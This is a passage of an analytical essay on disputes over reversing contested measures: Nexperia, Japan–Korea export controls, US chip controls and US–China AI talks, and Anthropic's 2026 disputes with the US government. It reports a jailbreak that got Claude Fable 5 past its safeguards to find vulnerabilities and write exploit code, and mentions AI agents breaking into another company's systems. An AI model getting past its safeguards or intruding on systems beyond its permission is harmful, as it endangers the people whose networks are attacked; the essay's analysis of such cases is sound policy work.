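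The Dutch order would have expired after one year, on 30 September 2026, even if Karremans had not suspended it. By then the companies were fighting mainly over the court's measures. On 2 November the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day. Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) also reported that Nexperia was claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries for building a rival supply chain.

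The Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports the terms of the chamber's ruling, partly from Wingtech's filings. The court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and barred it from using the Chinese injunction to stop Nexperia from selling assets. Most breaches would bring fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

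The court also let its appointees look for investors. Wingtech says the appointees had proposed that it keep the Chinese business while outsiders take control of the rest, a plan it called expropriation. The appointees deny that they are trying to divide the company or currently preparing to sell a majority of it. They also argue that reversing the change in control by returning Nexperia to Wingtech could endanger the company in countries that restrict Chinese-owned suppliers.

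### What a minister can give back

In both disputes, officials met while the contested measures were in force, and a partial step failed to satisfy the side that wanted full reversal. Moon's office responded to Japan's easing of photoresist licences in much the same terms as MOFCOM later used for the Dutch suspension. Neither South Korea nor China broke off talks over the incomplete step.

South Korea's suspension worked better than the Dutch one. South Korea kept its notice to end the intelligence pact suspended for forty months, and the pact stayed in force throughout. This gave Japan and the United States the continued flow of intelligence they wanted. Wingtech wanted its votes back, which the Dutch suspension could not deliver. A party offered a suspension should therefore check whether the suspended measure is the one causing the harm.

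Japan and South Korea also matched most of each other's steps, but only after nearly four years. Within weeks, China allowed chip exports and the Netherlands suspended its order, but the two then ran short of concessions to trade. The Dutch government had little left to offer except formally revoking the suspended order.

Court rulings were an obstacle in both cases. Japan wanted relief from judgments that no Korean president could cancel. Yoon arranged for someone else to pay them, which was possible because the judgments were for money. The Dutch government could perhaps help to arrange a good price for some of Wingtech's shares, but Wingtech is asking for control, which only the court can restore. A government that demands reversal should first find out which parts of the loss the other government can restore.

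### Suppliers that stay

Koreans who boycotted Japan in 2019 largely came back. Uniqlo's Korean sales dropped by about 40 per cent early in the boycott, and many people cancelled holidays there. But Korean visits to Japan, which had been 7.5 million in 2018, recovered to almost 7 million in 2023 and reached 8.8 million in 2024. Industrial customers have less reason to return to an old supplier, even if they trust it as much as before.

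Suppose a cut-off would cost a chipmaker 200. A second supplier would cost 30 to set up, or 3 a year over ten years ignoring interest, and its product would cost 2 a year more. The total is 5 a year, so the chipmaker should add the supplier only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 2.5 per cent a year. Once the 30 is spent, only the extra 2 a year counts, and the chipmaker should keep the supplier as long as the chance is above 1 per cent a year. If an export control raises the chance from 2 per cent to above 2.5 per cent, the chipmaker should add a second supplier, and should keep it even if repeal returns the chance to 2 per cent.

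The Korean trade figures for 2022 fit the first half of this account. They predate the repeal, so we cannot tell from them how many buyers of hydrogen fluoride returned to Japan afterwards. But Soulbrain and SK Materials had already built their plants, and the repeal did not remove that capacity.

Each half of Nexperia has been replacing what the other supplied. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. In August 2026 the Chinese side announced that it could get nearly all its wafers from Chinese suppliers, as 任 (2026) reported in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*. It also claimed to have delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. These are the company's own claims, published by Chinese state media. The delivery figure implies about 44 billion chips a year, compared with the more than 110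 billion that Nexperia reports for the whole group. Even so, if Wingtech regained its votes now, it would control two supply chains built to operate without each other.

Substitution also changes who benefits from delay. Delay had strengthened Iran's position, but it weakened Japan's hold over Korean buyers of hydrogen fluoride. Each year Seoul could wait more comfortably, and Tokyo had less to give up by repealing its export controls. Delay helped Seoul much less with photoresists, where Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of Korean imports in 2022.

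## Compute: American chip controls and the US–China AI talks

Chinese buyers of AI chips have had four years to find substitutes, as South Korean buyers of hydrogen fluoride did, though an advanced chip is much harder to replace than a chemical. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which included nearly all the best ones, and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of weapons design and surveillance.

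At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on how much computing it did and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the second limit, so those versions needed licences too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. It has kept most of Biden's other restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

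### What each side calls the first wrong

American chip controls were China's first concern. Chinese officials treated them as an attack on the country's rise and regularly asked the United States to remove them. In November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the latest controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to the state-run Global Times.

American officials complain about the Chinese military's use of American chips, chip smuggling, and Chinese distillation of American models. Only military use can explain the 2022 controls, because there was no need to smuggle the chips while they were legal to buy, and American developers began to complain loudly about distillation only in early 2025. China therefore has the stronger argument about who acted first, unless its army's use of American chips was already wrong. No treaty prohibited that use, though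 a government is free to stop sales to a rival's army.

Washington has also licensed sales that are hard to reconcile with its complaint. From December 2025 through May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. A university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought advanced Nvidia chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

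The best-known smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it sent some of them to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in early December that his company had broken no trade laws.

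The distillation charge is the hardest to judge. The American developer Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of covertly building its Kimi K3 model with know-how from Anthropic. Khalid (2026) notes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that Moonshot released K3 only fifteen days after Anthropic restored global access to its Fable 5 model. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought this was too little time to collect the outputs, train a model of that size and release it. Moonshot credits its own design, and the administration has published no proof.

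The fifteen-day window is a good defence against the charge of copying Fable 5, but it does less to rule out copying from older Claude models. Also, if Anthropic "restored" access on 1 July, some people presumably had access before then. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, objected more generally that if copying outputs were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier. His objection does not settle how much copying helps a laboratory that is good at everything else.

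Even if the distillation charge is true, China could not undo the result, because K3's weights are already public. American negotiators could still ask for a promise to stop distilling, or for compensation.

### The truces of 2025

China's clearest demand for reversal in these years concerned tariffs. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to 145 per cent and 125 per cent respectively. China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, some of which are used in magnets for motors and weapons. On 24 April its Commerce Ministry said that if Washington really wanted to solve the problem, it should cancel all its unilateral tariffs on China and settle the differences through equal dialogue. This read like a precondition, though the ministry did not say it would refuse to meet.

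A week later the ministry announced that the Americans had repeatedly asked for talks and that it was considering them. On 10 May Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Geneva with all the tariffs still in force. Each side agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, cancelling 91 and suspending the other 24 for ninety days. China thus got most of what it had asked for within three weeks, but through an agreement that required it to lower its own tariffs too. Its announcement that the Americans had asked for talks also made its attendance look less like a retreat.

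The truce soon weakened. Washington complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly, and in May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After another meeting, in London in June, China promised to issue licences faster and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

In late September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. This "affiliates rule" could have covered thousands of subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare earth controls, which would have applied even to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the two governments suspended the affiliates rule and China's October controls for a year.

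Both suspended measures were only weeks old. The chip controls of 2022 and the rare earth licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force. In practice, the two governments chose late September 2025 as their baseline date, which spared them an argument about the previous three years. China got the affiliates rule suspended by taking a gain of its own and trading it, as India did at Pangong lake, rather than by refusing to talk.

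The choice of baseline still matters. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times that Chinese officials see any new American control as a violation of the Busan agreement. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027.

### Talks about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, nineteen months after the US chip controls took effect. Former Biden administration officials have since said that the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to unwinding the controls. If so, China made reversal a condition for making progress in the talks rather than for starting them. This is one side's recollection, and the former officials have some interest in explaining why the talks achieved so little.

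China did not insist on that condition in every case. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in place, and Biden tightened them two weeks later.

The Geneva dialogue then lapsed. It had not resumed by May 2026, when MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged the two governments to revive it in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. They thought the time was right because the limited release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, had raised security fears. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Argentine outlet Perfil, Chinese officials worried that Americans would use Mythos against China and asked why Anthropic would not let Chinese users have it for ordinary purposes.

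By late August both governments expected to discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. On 30 August, terms for the talks appeared on Yuyuantantian, a social media account in the state broadcaster CCTV's network that officials often use to hint at policy. The post said the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. It also insisted that the participants jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

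This was a precondition, but it did not require Washington to withdraw the chip controls. The second demand bears on them indirectly, because if the two governments agreed on what counts as a security threat, China could argue that a ban on renting chips for, say, an online shop is a matter of competition, not security. The post also described American proposals for AI safety as an attempt to turn American limits into default rules for everyone.

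Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, three weeks after the post. Trump had not introduced common audit rules for American companies, and four days after the meeting he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China had lost nothing formally, because a broadcaster's account had set the terms and officials could treat a first meeting as preliminary rather than "substantive". The terms were also vague enough to drop easily, like those for the nuclear talks.

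The two delegations agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on further talks. Bessent wanted those talks to cover runaway AI agents and attacks by groups that no government controls, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Greer, who attended, said that nobody brought up export controls in the AI discussion. He also said the American side had excluded all export controls that were "national security issues" from that week's trade talks.

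The organisation of the talks, however, still linked AI safety to trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same officials therefore discussed runaway agents, tariffs and rare earths at the same round of meetings. Although their agenda separated AI safety from chips, a trade dispute could still delay both.

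Observers disagree about how much Xi wanted the controls loosened. Roytburg called it one of Xi's top requests that week. But neither government mentioned the controls in its early accounts of the summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden. Chan thought Beijing had grown confident in its own chips. Triolo suspected that both governments were keeping quiet because people at home would treat any movement on the controls as a concession. If Triolo is right, the silence is weak evidence of what Xi asked for in private.

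### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November 2026 Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access.

The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China, as *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported. Companies headquartered in the United States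 are exempt from the licence requirement for shipments to those five countries.

China's Commerce Ministry did not name the countermeasures it had threatened. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said that differences the two sides could not resolve for now "should be managed in a constructive way". Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation of chips, in two or three years, once better chips existed.

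The summit also produced an understanding on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). In China's account, Xi said more loosely that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Without a text, either government could later deny having accepted a limit on its forces.

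Officials had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. In a commentary published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' meeting had not replaced it. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, had told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed, because Beijing could see the Americans fighting among themselves over chips and did not know whom to talk to.

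Other talks went ahead. A joint working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. On the 24th China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, and soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while the Americans decided what they wanted, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

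Washington instead announced plans on 25 November for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. On 2 December, China's Commerce Ministry again called on the United States to end its unilateral restrictions, according to Sky News Arabia. By then, China had still not carried out its threat over the chip rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

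### Has either government demanded full reversal first?

Neither government appears to have made full reversal a condition for attending talks on AI. The table lists the demands that come closest and who made them.

| Date | Who made the demand | What they wanted | Was it a condition for AI talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese officials, as former American officials recall | An end to the chip controls | No, they raised it at the talks as the price of progress |
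| August 2026 | Yuyuantantian, a state-linked account | Equal rules for American companies and a jointly drawn line between security and competition | Yes, for "substantive" talks, but it did not demand an end to the chip controls |
| September 2026 | American officials | An answer to the distillation charge | No, they planned to raise it at the talks |
| 17 November 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry | An end to the new chip rule, and consultation | No, it threatened countermeasures |
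| 2 December 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry | An end to unilateral restrictions | No, it did not mention AI talks |

The only explicit precondition came from commentary. People who follow China closely take such accounts seriously, and ignoring this one would be a mistake, but an American official who treated it as the Chinese government's position would have expected the September meeting to fail. In its official statements, the government demands reversal but does not say what happens to the dialogue without it.

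China had good reasons not to go further. Refusing to discuss AI would have deprived it of a channel for handling incidents that could harm Chinese networks too, and Washington had shown no sign of wanting the talks enough to offer chips in exchange. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need at once. Its October 2025 rare-earth controls led to a suspension in three weeks.

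### A concession that came late

In December 2025, after more than three years of controls, the Trump administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This was a partial reversal, because Blackwell chips remained off limits and each sale needed a licence. Washington took 25 per cent of the proceeds but asked Beijing for nothing on AI safety in return.

Khalid writes that Beijing told customs officers not to admit the chips and told Chinese companies to hold their orders. It later let a small number of companies buy limited quantities. The delay left Nvidia with unsold stock and a $400 million charge in the first half of 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly away, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Three days later Bessent said China could still buy the H200 under licence but that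 there had been "a paucity of orders".

Similarly, when Washington cleared the H20 for export to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

Khalid concludes that the concession "arrived after the customer had stopped needing the product". Market figures partly support him. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34 per cent to 21 per cent. But these shares partly reflect what Beijing allowed companies to buy, so they cannot show what the companies would have chosen.

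The companies' behaviour suggests that they still wanted American chips. Early in 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance sent Nvidia suggested changes to the Commerce Department's planned conditions on H200 sales, according to a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Chinese firms were also renting so much advanced computing abroad that Washington wrote a rule to stop them. After shipments stopped, Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times that companies intending to run models on the H200 would have to revise their plans. Other analysts told the paper that Chinese chips could already do much of that work, but the paper is state-run and has an incentive to quote people with that view.

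So the H200 was still worth much of what it had been to Chinese developers, although it had lost most of its value as a concession to their government. Beijing wants orders to go to Huawei and Cambricon, the leading Chinese suppliers, because those orders fund the development of better chips. Large imports of H200s would have taken those orders away. Lifting the controls in 2025 was therefore worth less to Beijing than it would have been in 2022, and may even have been unwelcome.

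Another explanation is that Beijing did not trust the supply to last. A company that builds its data centre around a foreign chip suffers if shipments stop. Washington had blocked the H20 for about three months before clearing it again, and shipments of the H200 stopped within a year of its clearance. Nvidia's announcement does not show that Washington caused the H200 stoppage, but a Chinese official who had urged companies not to rely on the chip would have felt vindicated. If Beijing mainly wanted to protect its own chipmakers, a longer-lasting licence would not have helped. If it mainly feared another cut-off, the United States might have restored some of the concession's value by promising not to withdraw it for several years.

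Washington offered its second-tier chip and kept the best ones, so Beijing's cool response doesn't show how it would react to an offer of Blackwell chips or to repeal of the whole system. But China complained for years about losing access to American chips and then turned most of them away, which shows that the side making a concession should not assume it will matter to the other side as much as the original injury did.

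### Relaxing the controls first

One argument for relaxing the chip controls before negotiations is that, while the United States withholds chips, Chinese officials can see every American suggestion about AI risk as another way to hold China back. Other governments share the suspicion. Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Relaxing the controls first would make such suspicions harder to sustain. The controls also still do China some harm, so relief from them is still worth something to it.

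Osgood advised making such a gesture small, announced and easy to survive. Selling chips meets this standard poorly, since Washington could not get them back if China took advantage. Renting out computing meets it much better, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can see how much a Chinese customer uses and can cut off access in a day. Washington could therefore suspend the remote-access part of the November rule for six months, let Chinese companies rent up to a fixed amount, and invite Beijing to respond. But it could not take back a model that a Chinese developer had trained in the meantime.

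The obvious objection to a gesture is that Washington relaxed its control on the H200 without asking for anything and, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, received nothing for AI safety. Defenders of a gesture can answer that this was a sale with a 25 per cent charge, which hardly anyone would see as conciliatory. But Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, in November 2026, and have signalled that they want stricter controls, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that a suspension would outlast the new session.

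### Keeping them as leverage

Supporters of the controls can point out that they still constrain China. In forecasts made before the November rule, rented data centres abroad supplied a large share of China's advanced computing, and China cannot quickly replace that much. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, told Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of building large training clusters. On this view, the United States would be foolish to lift the controls before talks, because China might offer concessions for them during negotiations, and NATO likewise kept its missiles in place until it had a treaty.

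Bessent makes a different argument for the same policy. He says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If that is the purpose of the controls, Washington should not lift them for any concession China is likely to offer. But then the controls give Washington no leverage in the talks, because China has no reason to offer inspections or limits on training if the Americans will not lift the controls in return.

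The leverage from chip controls also shrinks as Chinese chipmakers improve. In the invented trade used earlier to explain linkage, China gained 30 from the withdrawal of a chip rule and lost 10 by admitting inspectors to its data centres. If Chinese chipmakers improved fast enough to halve the value of withdrawal every two years, it would be worth less than 10 after a little over three years, and China would no longer accept inspections in return. A government that means to trade its controls should therefore decide fairly soon what it wants for them, while one that only wants to slow a rival down can keep them for as long as they work.

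China also has leverage. Each tightening of American chip controls risks Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports, and analysts expect such a response if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill to align allies' sales of chipmaking machines with American limits. American officials who count on the controls to win concessions have to weigh those gains against the concessions China can win with its own export controls.

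### Holding the safety talks separately

The remaining option is to leave chips alone and talk about shared dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to hold these talks and to begin with common understanding rather than commitments. They cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet specialists worked on verification methods while their governments competed in almost everything else. Khalid proposes that the two governments agree on conduct, such as which civilian infrastructure is off limits and how each should respond when an autonomous system does something neither ordered. He notes that OpenAI's agents broke into another American company's systems in 2026 without Chinese involvement.

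The argument works because neither side has to make concessions to the other. If an American AI agent damages a Chinese hospital's network, both governments gain from a quick warning, whoever has more chips. Adding chip controls to the negotiation could only endanger a deal that both would sign anyway. The record since September supports leaving them out. The two sides agreed on a channel for incidents once nobody insisted on discussing chips, and their presidents reached the military understanding on the day the new rule took effect.

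These are modest results. The warning channel does not oblige anyone to act on a warning, and the military understanding rests only on the two sides' statements about it. Both were also relatively easy to reach, because neither government had to stop anything it was doing. Limits on training dangerous models would be much harder, because China would be accepting them while it was behind in AI. Its negotiators would probably ask why a country with fewer chips should also agree to use them less, and the talks would then turn to the chip controls even if they were not on the agenda.

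Verification would also bring chips back into the talks. A government that promises to limit large training runs has to let others find out how much computing its companies use, including what they rent abroad. The November rule, though it caused resentment, requires data centres to apply for a licence before they provide Chinese companies with enough computing for training runs of that size. American officials will use the applications to refuse customers, but an agreement on training would need much the same records.

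## Deployment rights: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

The chip rules limit what foreign companies can train. In 2026 the US government also tried to control the use of models that Anthropic, an American developer, had already trained. It argued with the company first over what the armed forces could do with Claude, and then over who could have the newest versions. Both disputes show how reversal works for a model already in use, but they are weak evidence about relations between states, because the US government can compel Anthropic, while neither Washington nor Beijing can compel the other.

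### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The directive arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls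 of this kind. Neither of Anthropic's published accounts mentions an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, though officials may have made one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Customers worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches both models off | No customers | No customers |
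| 26 June | The department approves a limited return of Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | No customers yet | The same organisations, with wider access under discussion |
| 1 July | Anthropic brings Fable 5 back | Customers worldwide | At least the approved organisations |

The department's letter of 26 June did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that their talks had made significant progress. Four days later, he announced the end of the controls and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had released the model on 9 June without such approval.

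### Two accounts of the risk

The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026), Amazon took this finding to the White House. The order gave no details, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic and the press.

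Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards stop Fable 5 customers from using the same abilities, and a small flaw in them might be the first sign of a larger one.

Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin around the dangerous ones, and it maintains that Amazon's method got past the safeguards only within that margin.

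These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples revealed nothing new, though Anthropic ran them and had a strong interest in the result. They can't show what a determined attacker might have got from the same method. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, also examined the safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both the old and the new versions were extraordinarily strong. If they did, the department's own experts gave it little reason to keep the order in force.

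The order also fitted the risk badly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by cutting off its own foreign engineers while every American customer kept using Fable 5 with the flaw unfixed.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. An older model answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

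The company also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale to rate how severe a jailbreak is. The scale would score how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A government that accepted such a scale could say in advance which findings would lead it to act.

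Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Neither side published an agreement making the promises a condition of lifting the controls, so it is hard to say how much Washington gained from the order that it could not have gotten by asking.

### Withdrawal first, terms afterwards

Releasing Fable 5 gave Anthropic an advantage, and the government made Anthropic reverse the release before discussing terms. In the running example, A should reverse first only if it thinks the chance of agreement is at least two-thirds. Anthropic didn't have that choice because the law required it to take the model down, which it did within hours, without knowing when it could put it back. A state could refuse the same demand from a rival.

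From then on, the order was itself a measure that somebody had to reverse, and the government kept most of it in force until it had the new classifier. The government could wait because Anthropic and its customers bore most of the losses. Suppose the developer loses 10 units for each week of a shutdown and the government loses 1. The developer would accept conditions that made it lose up to 20 units to avoid two more weeks of shutdown. The government would wait those two weeks for any concession worth more than 2.

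The government did lose something, because American organisations could not use Mythos 5 to defend their networks. That probably explains why it approved the version with fewer safeguards first. That version's users were few and vetted, and the government wanted them to have it.

There is a case for withdrawing a model before any discussion, because a developer can restore access in a day but no later agreement can undo the harm from an attacker using a jailbreak to break into a hospital. If a shutdown does 20 units of harm in total and a serious flaw would do 1,000, the shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious flaw is above 2 per cent. On 12 June, with only Amazon's report to go on, an official could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. The chance presumably fell once experts had checked the report, and an order that stayed in force after that served mainly as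 leverage. Nobody outside the talks knows when officials were satisfied.

Anthropic objects that no developer can stop every narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over each one would halt new releases across the industry. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a fair process based on technical evidence.

A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that lifting the order undid half to three-quarters of the damage the ban had done to his pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic. In his model, the rest remained because investors now knew that the government could do it again. That is one person's model, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Foreign customers have a stronger reason than investors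 to remain wary. Like the Korean chipmakers after 2019, they may want a second supplier even though the first has resumed deliveries.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

Anthropic could withdraw and restore Fable 5 within weeks because it hosted the model and could stop answering requests. When access returned, every customer's requests went through the new classifier, whether or not the customer wanted it. The company could not take back the answers people had collected between 9 and 12 June, which matters to the distillation charge against Moonshot.

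If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, others would have had three days to copy them before the order, and nobody could have recalled the copies. The classifiers would not have helped much, because they run alongside the model and anyone with a copy of the weights could leave them out. The government could still have punished Anthropic, but the two would have had to negotiate about limiting the damage, for instance by using the model to find and repair vulnerable software before attackers reached it.

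The models Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon are an intermediate case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon can remove the model at any time. Only the party that runs the machines can withdraw a model, so a model with published weights can be fully withdrawn only if everyone who has a copy removes it.

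### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a person making the decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

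Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, thought a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on the 26th.

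The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March.

Each side could claim that the other had moved first. The two restrictions had been in place for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude, so if that was the status quo, the demand to remove them was the new step. The Pentagon took the law as its baseline. In its view, soldiers were entitled to use their equipment in any lawful way, and Anthropic had taken away part of that entitlement by adding its own limits.

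### Talking while the measures stood

Neither side appears to have refused to talk until the other withdrew its measure. Hegseth's deadline was an ultimatum about a contract term. Anthropic kept its restrictions while it negotiated, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the contract, sent Amodei new wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

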